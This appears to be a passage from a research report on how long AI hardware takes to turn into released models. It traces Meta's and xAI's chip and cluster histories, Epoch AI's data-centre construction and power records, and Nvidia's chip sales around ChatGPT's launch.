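Zuckerberg gave more detail to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Mark Zuckerberg*. Meta had begun to recommend posts from people users did not follow, which raised the number of candidate posts from thousands to hundreds of millions. It lacked the computing power to catch up with TikTok as quickly as it wanted. Zuckerberg decided to order enough chips for Reels and the feed and then to "double that". He thought the spare capacity would go toward training large models of some kind, probably for content.

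This is good evidence for what the chips were for, but it does not settle when Meta ordered them. Patel said he was assuming the year was 2022 and invited Zuckerberg to correct him. Zuckerberg explained the reasons for the order but never gave a date. The October 2022 call fits the assumption fairly well. An analyst on the call asked about higher capital spending than investors had expected, and in 2024 Zuckerberg remembered the decision as "somewhat controversial". But Wehner named no particular chip and did not mention doubling an order.

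The 2022 call is a stronger source on Meta's motives than Zuckerberg's 2024 account. Wehner spoke before ChatGPT's launch, so he could not have fitted his explanation to it. Zuckerberg was explaining a choice that had turned out well, although he did not claim much foresight and said that the decision "came from being behind".

The launch of ChatGPT changed what Meta used its chips for. Zuckerberg told Patel that after ChatGPT and the new image generators came out, Meta set up a second AI group, in addition to its research laboratory, to build leading models for its products. By March 2024 Meta had two clusters of 24,576 chips each, and Meta (2024) said it was using this cluster design to train Llama 3.

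Meta could not change its cooling systems in time for the H100s, so it kept air cooling, according to sysdesign-wiki's *How Meta trains large language models at scale* (2024), a summary of a post by Meta's engineers. It also gave its two clusters different networks because it had not run either kind at this scale. One used a form of Ethernet that Meta had run for four years, but only with up to about 4,000 chips. The other used InfiniBand, which Meta had run with up to 16,000 chips in a research cluster. Meta designed the Ethernet cluster to be quick to build and trained the largest Llama 3 model on it.

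Meta released the versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 18 April 2024, the same day as the podcast (Zuckerberg and Patel, 2024, *Interview with Dwarkesh Patel on Llama 3*). The version with 405 billion parameters was still training and came out on 23 July. The 70-billion version was still improving after about 15 trillion tokens, but Meta stopped training it to start testing ideas for Llama 4. Deciding when to end a training run can therefore also be a decision about where to use scarce chips.

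The total lag from the October 2022 call to release was about 18 months for the two smaller versions and 21 months for the largest. The early order may have mattered less to these dates than Zuckerberg's story suggests. If Meta had ordered in December 2022 and waited six months, the chips would have arrived in mid-2023, about ten months before the first release. H100s were scarce, so the wait could have been longer, and ordering early at least gave Meta a place in the queue. The order may have mattered more to how many chips Meta could spare. Meta planned to have 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, about seven times as many as in the two clusters, and much of its capacity went to recommendations and to running models for users.

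Measuring the race effect requires separating the purchase of the chips from their use. If Meta ordered the chips before ChatGPT came out, the purchase belongs to the old trend, even though another rivalry, with TikTok, prompted it. The decision to use tens of thousands of them for language models was probably partly a race effect, but it may not have changed Meta's capital spending or Nvidia's sales, because the chips were already on order. The race doesn't explain all of that decision, since Meta had published a strong language model, LLaMA, by the time GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and some of the work on it must have started earlier.

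### Grok 3 and Colossus 1

xAI made all its decisions about Grok 3 after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because Musk did not found the company until July 2023 (Fortune, 2024). R&D World reports that xAI trained Grok 2 on only 8,000 chips. According to Epoch AI, xAI first tried to arrange capacity for Grok 3 with Oracle's cloud business, then bought its own chips to move faster.

xAI put 100,000 H100s in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and called the cluster Colossus. It is now known as Colossus 1. The cluster came online over the Labor Day weekend of 2024, and Musk wrote that the project had taken 122 days "from start to finish". If the count ended on 2 September, it began on 3 May. But measuredai, in *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, has the cluster coming online in July, which would move the start to March. A site can begin training before all its chips are running, as Stargate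 Abilene did, so the two dates may refer to different stages.

It is also unclear what the 122 days include. Deploying the chips took 19 days, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer*, which would leave about 100 days for the building, its power and its cooling. xAI probably ordered the chips before the count began, because orders of this size usually took about six months to arrive. Finding the money and the site must also have taken time. The factory was already standing, so the project was closer to converting a building than to constructing a new data center.

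Most of the many sources that repeat the 122-day figure rely on people with an interest in it. Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* attributes it to xAI. Kennedy's *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster* repeats it in an account of a tour sponsored by Supermicro, which helped build the cluster, and discloses the sponsorship. Two other dates allow a rougher check. Musk founded xAI in July 2023 and the cluster was running by early September 2024, so financing, chip orders and construction together took at most about 14 months. Epoch AI usually gives one to two years for a data center of this kind, so xAI was fast even if the 122 days leave out a good deal of the work.

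xAI then doubled the cluster to about 200,000 chips in a reported 92 days, which would have ended in early December 2024, and later built larger sites such as Colossus 2. Musk wrote in early January 2025 that Grok 3's pretraining was complete, and xAI released the model on 17 February. The release lag was about six weeks, compared with six to seven months for GPT-4. A company trying to catch up has reason to keep this wait short, but one model is not enough to show that competition shortened it.

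Grok 3 came out nine to ten months after work on the factory apparently began, and 19 months after xAI was founded. That was almost 27 months after ChatGPT's release, and nearly two-thirds of that time had passed before the 122-day construction of Colossus 1 began. Building quickly still made a large difference. If Colossus 1 had taken the usual one to two years and nothing else had changed, Grok 3 would have come out between October 2025 and October 2026.

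### The dates compared

| Model | Earliest dated hardware step | Pretraining | Public release | Total lag | In place before 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Supercomputer design with Microsoft, from about March 2021 | Ended August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | About 24 months | Hardware, pretraining and the first outside tests |
| Gemini 1.0 | No dated purchase; joint project reported March 2023 | Under way in May 2023 | 6 December 2023 (Pro); 8 February 2024 (Ultra) | 8 to 9 months (Pro); 10 to 11 months (Ultra) | The chip design and an unknown share of the chips |
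| Llama 3 | AI expansion in the 2023 budget, by October 2022 | Largest version still training in April 2024 | 18 April 2024 (8B and 70B); 23 July 2024 (405B) | About 18 months (8B and 70B); 21 months (405B) | The spending plan and probably the chip order |
| Grok 3 | Work on Colossus 1, from about May 2024 | Finished by early January 2025 | 17 February 2025 | 9 to 10 months | Only the factory building and the H100 design |

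The total lags start from different steps, so they don't rank the companies by speed. GPT-4's lag includes the design of a new type of supercomputer, while Gemini's starts with a news report about a project using chips that Google may already have had. Measured from a common starting point, ChatGPT's launch, the first releases came after 3, 12, 17 and 27 months, in the order of the table.

This is roughly the order we would expect from lead times, with reallocation ahead of a new cluster, but Llama 3 does not fit well. If Meta had ordered its chips before ChatGPT, it should have reacted about as quickly as Google, yet its first Llama 3 models came out four months after Gemini Pro. Chips on order are less useful than chips already running, and the H100s may have arrived slowly during 2023, or Meta may have needed time to get its new networks working. Meta also released Llama 2 in the meantime.

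The histories also test the nine-month allowance for pretraining and release. GPT-4 took about ten months if LifeArchitect's starting date is right, and Gemini Pro took at least seven. Grok 3 took five and a half months from the completion of its cluster, or up to seven and a half if training began in July. Nine months therefore looks reasonable for an established laboratory in 2022 or 2023 but too long for xAI. Using xAI's five and a half months instead would move every predicted release date three and a half months earlier.

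### Why four histories are weak evidence

Researchers can trace these models because their developers finished and publicly discussed them. An abandoned run, or a cluster that came too late to be useful, would not normally leave a public record. Koeva Brooks could count the delayed and abandoned projects in her sample of new plants, but nobody has published a comparable count for training runs.

Slow projects are also missing because they finish later. Suppose that companies started equal numbers of projects in December 2022 that would take one, two, three and four years. By March 2025, just after Grok 3's release, only the one- and two-year projects would have finished, so an observer would have put the average at 1.5 years instead of the true 2.5. Colossus 1 is a further source of bias because it became famous for its speed. Its 122 days are a useful lower limit on how long a well-funded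 company needs, but a poor guide to how long most companies take.

Company statements also introduce errors. LifeArchitect quotes OpenAI's paper as describing eight months of safety work before GPT-4's launch, but the system card gives six. The time from the end of training to the release was between 6.4 and 7.4 months, depending on the day in August when training ended. A difference of this size hardly affects an estimate of a two-year lag, but it would matter to anyone trying to show that competition brought the release forward by a month or two. The companies also choose which steps to date. OpenAI gave the month when training ended but not when it started, and xAI publicized its construction time without saying when it ordered the chips.

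The biggest gap in these histories is that they don't show what would have happened without the race. Musk might have started an AI company even without ChatGPT, although Grok 3 looks like the clearest product of the race. If he had not, other customers would probably have bought xAI's chips, because demand was so high. Epoch AI estimates that the chipmaker TSMC produced one to two million H100s in 2024, so xAI's first 100,000 equaled 5% to 10% of a year's output. The race may only have moved those chips into one large cluster.

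Experience accounts for part of the difference between GPT-4's lag of 24 months and Grok 3's of nine or ten, so the race between AI developers can't explain all of it. When Microsoft and OpenAI started, nobody had run clusters of that size. By 2023, Eric Boyd of Microsoft could say that the company offered the same style of infrastructure to other customers as standard. xAI began its cluster after suppliers had learned from several years of such projects, and it could have built faster than OpenAI and Microsoft had in 2021 even with no rival to catch.

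## Construction and power records of AI data centers

Construction records cover many more projects than the four model histories, including some that are late or unfinished. Epoch AI publishes dated histories of 99 AI data centers, most of them in the United States. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that these data centers held about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%. Their histories are the best available evidence on how long the new-campus route takes, the least certain of the four routes in the lead-time model.

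Epoch AI adds a planned site only after construction has started and only if it has a good chance of being completed, so its records omit projects that developers dropped during planning.

### How Epoch AI dates a site

Epoch AI combines satellite images with permits and company statements. Free images, available about every three days, show land clearing and new buildings. Commercial images are sharp enough to count cooling units and backup generators. Permit applications often give the number of buildings planned.

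Epoch AI looks for three milestones at each large site. The first is the start of visible land clearing or construction. The second is the start of operation, when there is evidence that a building is drawing power for computing. The third is when the whole site can draw one gigawatt, roughly the demand of a million American homes.

Satellite images rarely show whether the chips inside a building are running. Epoch AI therefore assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows time to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch AI waits for evidence that it has been installed.

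The later records suggest that the default of 150 days from roof to operation is often too short. At Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, building 11 had its roof by 10 May 2025. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that it was operating by 23 December, 227 days later. Building 4 at Stargate Abilene had its roof by 26 September 2025 and started operating about 239 days later, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Both operating dates are estimates, but they imply that the default can put the start of operation two or three months too early.

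Epoch AI usually estimates power from the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat:

*IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

*facility power = IT power × peak PUE*

IT power is the electricity the computing equipment uses, and facility power also includes cooling, lighting and losses. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of facility power to IT power. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from non-computing equipment.

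The same cooling unit can remove up to twice as much heat as the model predicts, or half as much, depending on how fast its fans run. Errors in practice have been smaller. When Epoch AI could compare its estimates with other figures, such as those based on the number of chips, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of those figures. It had tuned the model partly on the same data, so this check makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is. Epoch AI estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Mistaking one type of equipment for another can cause a larger error. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

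Errors in estimates of a data center's power don't always change the date it passed one gigawatt by much. Epoch AI has six sources for Abilene's facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and uses 147 MW. At that figure, the site passed one gigawatt with its seventh building, in November 2026. At 190 MW, it would have done so with its sixth, in September. The choice between facility power and IT power can matter more. New Carlisle passed one gigawatt of facility power in March 2026 but didn't pass one gigawatt of IT power until October.

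### The average and the spread

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a build time of about 2.1 years for a gigawatt-scale data center. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2, its second Memphis site.

That range depended on forecasts that have turned out to be optimistic. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to reach one gigawatt in January 2026, Colossus 2 in February, Meta's Prometheus site in May and Abilene in July. According to later records, New Carlisle reached that level in March, Colossus 2 in June and Abilene in November. Prometheus was still below it in late November, when Epoch AI put its IT power at 676 MW, or about 810 MW of facility power at the usual ratio. The delays ranged from two months to more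 than six, even though all four sites were well advanced when Epoch AI made the forecasts.

### Stargate Abilene and New Carlisle

OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank announced Stargate, a $500 billion data center project, in January 2025. Land clearing at its Abilene site had begun almost eight months earlier. The first building took sixteen months from the start of land clearing, but only about eight from the announcement.

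The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the computing capacity at Abilene and New Carlisle as their buildings opened.

| Site | Buildings operating | Date | Months since land clearing began | Capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | 1 | September 2025 | 16 | 127,000 |
| Abilene | 2 | December 2025 | 19 | 255,000 |
| Abilene | 4 | May 2026 | 24 | 509,000 |
| Abilene | 6 | September 2026 | 27 | 764,000 |
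| Abilene | 8 | November 2026 | 29 | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | 7 | June 2025 | 16 | 300,000 |
| New Carlisle | 11 | December 2025 | 22 | 471,000 |
| New Carlisle | 16 | March 2026 | 25 | 686,000 |
| New Carlisle | 18 | October 2026 | 32 | 818,000 |
| New Carlisle | 32 | March 2028 (expected) | 49 | 1,746,000 |

Abilene's first two buildings went up unusually fast. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Crusoe, the developer, began vertical construction in September 2024 and had thousands of people working around the clock. Cleanview, which tracks energy and data center projects, had never measured a faster timeline. The site also already had a 200 MW substation dating from 2022. After an expansion in 2024, it could power both buildings.

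The next two buildings were slower, and their dates are less certain. Building permits gave March 2026 as their completion date. In April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted four buildings as operating. Oracle then wrote that 200 MW was running at Abilene, which is about what two buildings use, and Epoch AI moved its date for the third and fourth to 23 May. Cleanview, citing a press release from Crusoe, wrote that they were still not online in June. The final date in the table is also uncertain, since Epoch AI estimated it from the pace of an earlier building and Oracle had given no date.

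Data centers can also go offline after they open. In January 2026, winter weather damaged the liquid cooling at Abilene and took the data centers there offline for a few days, according to *OpenAI's Texas pullback*, a newsletter from the energy research firm Sightline Climate.

The first phase of the New Carlisle campus took between 7 and 20 months, depending on which dates are used for its start and end. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) dates the start of construction to September 2024 and reports that seven buildings were running within seven months. Epoch AI saw land clearing in February 2024 and estimates that the same buildings were operating in June 2025. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, opened the campus in October 2025.

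These counts leave out planning. WhatJobs' *Inside Amazon's Indiana AI Megaproject* says that site selection began in late 2022 and visits followed in spring 2023. If so, the first buildings took about two and a half years including planning, and the project may have begun before ChatGPT came out. However, WhatJobs is a recruitment website, and its date needs confirmation from a better source.

It is harder to say which released models came from these two campuses. OpenAI was running early training jobs at Abilene by July 2025, and New Carlisle is used both to train models and to run finished ones, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS opens $11B Project Rainier data center campus built for Anthropic* (2025). WhatJobs says that Anthropic was already training its latest Claude models there, but doesn't name them. Epoch AI's records list the companies that use each site but not the models trained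 there, and Epoch notes that the terms on which AI companies rent a particular data center are often secret. Without knowing where each model was trained, nobody can match a jump in capability to the opening of a particular building.

### Colossus 2 and Hyperion

xAI, which Epoch AI now lists as SpaceXAI, began clearing land for Colossus 2 on 28 February 2025, next to an existing building. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first cluster, of about 110,000 chips, to 19 October, less than eight months later. The site had 946 MW of IT power by mid-June 2026 and so had passed one gigawatt of facility power after 15 or 16 months. This was three or four months longer than xAI had projected, but still ten months less than New Carlisle took. xAI saved time by starting with a building and by generating its own electricity.

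Anthropic has also used Colossus 2, one of the fastest-built sites in the world, since June 2026. A company that can rent from a rival in this way doesn't have to wait for its own data center to be built.

Hyperion, Meta's campus in rural Louisiana, is a slower project. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta announced it in December 2024 as a $10 billion project and that the utility Entergy would build three gas power plants nearby. Land clearing began the same month. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, the first two buildings had roofs and most of their cooling by April 2026. Epoch AI expects the first phase to start operating in January 2028, about three years after work began.

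Epoch AI gave that date as January 2028 in November 2025 and still gave it a year later. In 2025 it expected computing capacity equivalent to 5 million H100s on completion, but for January 2028 it now gives 3.7 million in one place and 4.1 million in another. The plans have meanwhile grown. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* describes a campus with 5 GW of IT capacity, though Epoch AI has found no concrete evidence that Meta will build all of it at this site.

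Epoch AI's January 2028 date for the first two buildings may be inaccurate even though it has not changed. It is based on a Meta blog post and an assumption about when the gas plants will be finished, but a 1.8 GW grid connection was due in December 2026. Under Epoch AI's usual rule, the buildings could start operating soon after that connection, about a year before the published date. Either Meta has another reason to wait, such as the supply of chips, or the estimate is cautious.

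### Growth in the size of the largest site

Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100s in September 2024, and Colossus 2 had the equivalent of 1,475,000 at the end of November 2026. This increase of almost four doublings in 27 months fits Epoch AI's finding well.

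Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the doubling time for the largest site's power capacity at ten months, or 2.3-fold growth a year. The remaining growth in computing capacity, a factor of about 1.4 a year, comes from better chips, which do more computing per watt.

Epoch AI's series has no values from before ChatGPT's launch, so it cannot show whether growth changed afterward. The data probably include the world's largest site only from 2024 onward. Epoch AI also chose to start the series with Colossus 1, which it considers the point when the investment boom began to deliver completed data centers.

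Epoch AI has an older database of more than 500 GPU clusters and supercomputers, but it relies mainly on company disclosures and press reports. Combining it with the satellite data could make a change in method look like a change in growth.

The growth rate since 2024 is uncertain because it is estimated from ten record-setting observations. When Epoch AI randomly varied the capacities and dates within their likely errors, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold growth a year. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected growth to return to the trend when Hyperion and a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, open. A chart drawn in mid-2027 could therefore show a slowdown caused only by the timing of a few projects. The largest data center is also not always the largest training cluster, because its owner may divide it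 among several jobs.

### Waiting for electricity

Time to power, the wait between requesting electricity at a site and receiving it, can be longer than construction. In Northern Virginia it grew from two years to as much as seven between 2022 and 2024, according to Cleanview, as data center developers flooded utilities with requests. Ohio's largest utility stopped accepting new requests. This fits Zarnowitz's tentative finding about busy suppliers. A company that applied later in such a region faced a much longer lag than one that applied in 2022.

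The queues also contain many projects that nobody will build. By April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 GW, almost five times the state's record peak demand of about 85 GW. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, consider 311 GW of data center demand there "phantom". They work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the industry. Speculative filings began to slow when Texas required developers to pay at least $100,000 for a study of each request and to show that they controlled the land.

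Data centers also have to wait for electrical equipment. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020* gives lead times of 128 to 144 weeks for power transformers and 45 to 80 weeks for switchgear, which controls and protects electrical circuits. Introl sells services to data centers, and its figures may not apply to the biggest buyers. At 128 weeks, a transformer ordered on the day land clearing began at Abilene or New Carlisle would arrive 29 months later, more than a year after the first buildings there started running. Companies that build this quickly must order such equipment long before they break ground, or find existing equipment.

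Developers can avoid the queue by generating power on site. Large combined-cycle gas turbines, the most common kind in American gas power plants, now take up to seven years to arrive. Crusoe instead bought turbines derived from jet engines. It applied for a permit for a 360 MW plant at Abilene five months before the Stargate announcement, and Texas approved the permit in six days. Crusoe ordered ten turbines in December 2024, and a satellite image from late September 2025 showed five in place and five under construction. If these were the turbines ordered in December, the first five took about nine months from order to installation.

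xAI did something similar for Colossus 2, with gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* puts the generating capacity there at about 1.3 GW.

Building on-site power to save time is expensive. A data center building without chips typically costs $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt, according to Cleanview, but Crusoe's chief executive put his company's cost at $19.2 billion, including the gas plants. On-site power is also not always faster. New Carlisle, which runs on grid power, passed one gigawatt more than seven months before Abilene, although its land clearing had started less than four months earlier. Colossus 2, using its own turbines, was faster than both. Three sites are too few to separate the effect of the power source from that of the developer's skill.

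On-site power can also replace the wait for a grid connection with waits for permits and a gas pipeline. Project Jupiter, a Stargate campus in New Mexico, was to run entirely on its own gas turbines. The state's environment department received about 7,155 public comments and doubted that the two planned power plants could stay under the pollution limit for an easier permit. In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells, which emit less. The fuel cells still needed gas from a new pipeline, which the state had refused to let cross public land. In May, federal regulators opened a full review of the route. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their projected date for first power from 2027 to 2029, but in June Oracle still told investors that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027.

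Developers still plan to generate power on site. Epoch AI's April 2026 survey of the seven Stargate sites found that at least three would use on-site gas. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) reports that the largest campuses proposed in the first half of the year were still planned to be entirely off-grid, although combinations of grid and on-site power were becoming more common overall.

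### The delays of 2026

In early 2026, many news outlets reported that up to half of the year's new data center capacity would be late. The figure comes from Sightline Climate (2026), which was tracking 777 data centers of more than 50 MW, announced since 2024, with a combined capacity of 190 GW. About 140 of these projects, totaling at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026. Only about 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW was still only announced, although construction usually takes 12 to 18 months.

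Sightline's 30% to 50% was a prediction, not a count of projects already late. It was based partly on 2025, when 26% of the expected capacity was delayed. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) gives this as 26% of 110 projects, which would not equal 26% of capacity if the late projects were larger or smaller than average.

The claim grew stronger as other outlets repeated it. Knuhtsen and colleagues trace the later version to a Bloomberg article of 1 April, which used Sightline's data to argue that the American build-out depended on Chinese electrical parts. Within days, other outlets were writing that half of the data centers had been canceled. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) attributed the same 777 projects and 190 GW to another firm, Currence. Sightline had published those numbers in February, so the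 article does not independently confirm them.

Knuhtsen and colleagues reject the figure because so much of it consists of projects that never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. They say that two large technology companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. Their forecast of the capacity that the largest companies in North America would build for themselves by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months. SemiAnalysis and Sightline sell competing data, so neither is a neutral judge of the other.

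A third count, by the satellite data company SynMax, suggests that the two firms disagree less than the headlines imply. SynMax found that developers of nearly 600 projects had claimed they would bring more than 30 GW online in 2026, but it now considers about 10 GW likely. If 30% to 50% of Sightline's 16 GW were late, 8 to 11 GW would still open on time. The two counts cover different projects, but both give about 10 GW, and SemiAnalysis agrees that developers will miss the dates in most of their early announcements.

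Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that nearly 6 GW of data center capacity opened in 2025, more than in any earlier year, and that a Sightline analyst said 2026 was on track to beat that record. The delays are therefore a reason to distrust announced dates, but they are not evidence that construction is slowing.

Projects already under way are also delayed, usually by months. The cloud company Nebius and its developer planned to open the first 50 MW of a New Jersey site in four months, but Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that it took ten or eleven. Canceling a plan does not always reduce the capacity that gets built. OpenAI and Oracle dropped an expansion at Abilene in March 2026 after disputes over financing and changes in OpenAI's forecasts of its needs, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site.

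### How long a new campus takes

The four sites give a rough test of whether 18 to 36 months is a fair summary of the time a new campus takes.

| Site | Work began | First operation | One gigawatt of facility power | Main power source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | 8 months | 15 to 16 months | On-site gas |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | 16 months | 25 months | Grid |
| Abilene | May 2024 | 16 months | 29 months | On-site gas and grid |
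| Hyperion | December 2024 | 36 months (expected) | 36 months (expected) | Grid, with new gas plants |

The range is reasonable for gigawatt-scale campuses when measured from land clearing to the first gigawatt. Three of the four sites fall within it or at its edge, as does Epoch AI's average of 2.1 years. The range is too long for the first usable building, where a company can begin training. That building took 8 to 16 months at the three sites that have opened. The range also doesn't apply to chips installed in existing buildings.

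The range is probably too short to cover the whole time from a decision to a working campus. Knuhtsen and colleagues say a data center can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery. If planning takes 17 months, as Millar and colleagues found for ordinary commercial buildings, and the first building then takes 16 months, a decision made in December 2022 leads to a first building in September 2025.

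Abilene's first building opened that month, 34 months after ChatGPT's launch, and New Carlisle's first buildings opened 31 months after the launch. The match is partly luck, since nobody has published when the companies decided to build. If pretraining and release took nine more months, the first models trained in the fully operating buildings would have come out between about March and June 2026. The lead-time model's earliest date for this route was September 2024.

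## Chip sales, delivery times and laboratory spending

Companies can buy chips long before they can open a new data center campus, so chip sales were the earliest physical sign of the boom. Sales began rising sharply in the second quarter of 2023, about two years before the first buildings at New Carlisle and Abilene began operating.

In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the computing power of all available chips, not just those newly sold, has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That figure averages the 2023 surge with the slower growth after it.

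### Estimating chip sales

Nvidia reports its AI computing revenue every quarter but rarely says how many chips it sold. Epoch AI estimates the number by using Nvidia's comments to investors to split the revenue among chip models, then dividing each model's share by an estimated average price. For the H100 in 2023, that price ranges from $27,000 to $35,000, and the low price implies about 30% more chips than the high one.

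Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and its successor, the H200) and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so it is about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell.

The gaps in coverage cause more trouble for anyone looking for a change around ChatGPT's launch. The start of the estimates for AMD, Amazon and Huawei in 2024 creates a false jump. The total in Epoch AI's quarterly data rises 73% from the last quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2024, but sales by Nvidia and Google, which the data cover in both quarters, rose only 30%. For the months before ChatGPT, Nvidia is the only designer with usable figures. Its sales, added up from the same data, were:

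| Quarter | Chips sold | Computing power (H100e) | Change in computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | 226,000 | 71,000 | |
| Q3 2022 | 221,000 | 74,000 | +4% |
| Q4 2022 | 174,000 | 77,000 | +4% |
| Q1 2023 | 152,000 | 92,000 | +19% |
| Q2 2023 | 274,000 | 212,000 | +131% |
| Q3 2023 | 400,000 | 343,000 | +62% |
| Q4 2023 | 466,000 | 450,000 | +31% |

From the end of 2022 to the end of 2023, quarterly sales grew 5.8-fold, close to the sixfold growth that Juniewicz and You found for all designers. The exact quarters are less reliable, because Nvidia's financial quarters end in January, April, July and October, and Epoch AI converts them to calendar quarters by assuming constant sales within each. Reversing that conversion puts most of the jump in Nvidia's quarter from May to July 2023, five to eight months after ChatGPT's launch.

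The old trend is hard to establish. Sales barely grew during 2022, but the A100 was then near the end of its life, and some customers may have been waiting for the H100. In Epoch AI's longer series, the total computing power of Nvidia's chips grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019. When a total grows at a constant rate, the additions to it grow at the same rate, so quarterly sales on that trend would have reached 177,000 H100e by the end of 2023. Actual sales were about 2.5 times that. The 2.3-fold average includes part of the boom, so the old growth rate was probably lower, and sales were probably more than 2.5 times the old trend.

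Since 2024, growth has been close to that older rate again. Chip sales therefore appear to have jumped to a higher level and then resumed roughly their old growth rate, rather than accelerating permanently. At 2.3-fold growth a year, the jump put sales about 13 months ahead of the earlier trend.

### A new chip and new demand

Besides ChatGPT, Nvidia's H100 chip was an obvious cause of the surge. Nvidia was shipping it by October 2022, and one H100 provides about as much computing power as three A100s. Even if customers had bought only as many H100s as they had been buying A100s, the computing power sold each quarter would have roughly tripled.

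The table gives a rough split between better chips and more chips. In the last quarter of 2023, Nvidia sold 2.7 times as many chips as a year earlier, and the average chip was 2.2 times as powerful, which together make up the 5.8-fold increase. Compared with the spring of 2022, before Nvidia began switching to the new generation, the number of chips only doubled and the power of the average chip tripled. In both comparisons, the new generation accounts for a large part of the sixfold figure.

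An H100 cost about twice as much as an A100, and Epoch AI found that performance per dollar improved by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024. At the average prices in Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on Nvidia's AI chips rose about 4.6-fold during 2023. A new chip gives customers a reason to switch, but it doesn't by itself explain why their spending more than quadrupled.

Nvidia began selling Blackwell at the end of 2024. It was also a large improvement, with each chip in its most common servers equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, but Epoch AI estimates that newly installed computing power grew 2.7-fold in 2025. This suggests that a new generation isn't enough on its own to cause sixfold growth in a year. The comparison is imperfect, because doubling a small market takes far fewer factories than doubling a large one.

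Google also received more of its own TPUs during 2023, with quarterly deliveries rising 2.4-fold between the first and last quarters. The launch of Nvidia's H100 could not have prompted Google to buy more TPUs. Google was moving from the TPUv4 to the v5e at the time, so the two companies' product launches may have coincided, but a rise in demand common to both companies seems more likely.

This evidence doesn't separate the race effect from customer demand, but the sales figures establish the timing. Most of the 32,000 H100s sold in the last quarter of 2022 must have been ordered before ChatGPT came out, so they belong to the old trend. Sales jumped in mid-2023, about when the first chips ordered in response to ChatGPT would have arrived, given Edelman and Ho's six-month lead time for purchased chips. If installation took a quarter and pretraining and release took another nine months, the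 first models trained on those chips would have come out between about April and June 2024.

### The wait for an H100

The five to eight months between ChatGPT's launch and the jump in sales also give an indirect measure of delivery times, consistent with the six months Meta needed to add 10,000 A100s to a cluster. But this measure reflects deliveries to the earliest buyers. H100s were in short supply throughout 2023, and a company that ordered in the summer had to wait behind those that had ordered in the spring.

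In a shortage, a buyer's wait depends on how many chips earlier customers have ordered and how fast the supplier delivers them. At the rates Epoch AI estimates, Nvidia would have taken almost five months to deliver 500,000 H100s from the start of July 2023, but little more than two months from the start of April 2024, when quarterly Hopper sales were much larger. The wait for a buyer behind that many orders could therefore have halved even if demand had not fallen.

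The shortage seems to have eased in 2024, when rental prices fell. A one-year H100 rental cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Scarcity returned in 2026, when the hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30%. A delivery time measured in one of these periods is a poor guide to the others, which is another reason not to rely on a single value of *L* in the lead-time model.

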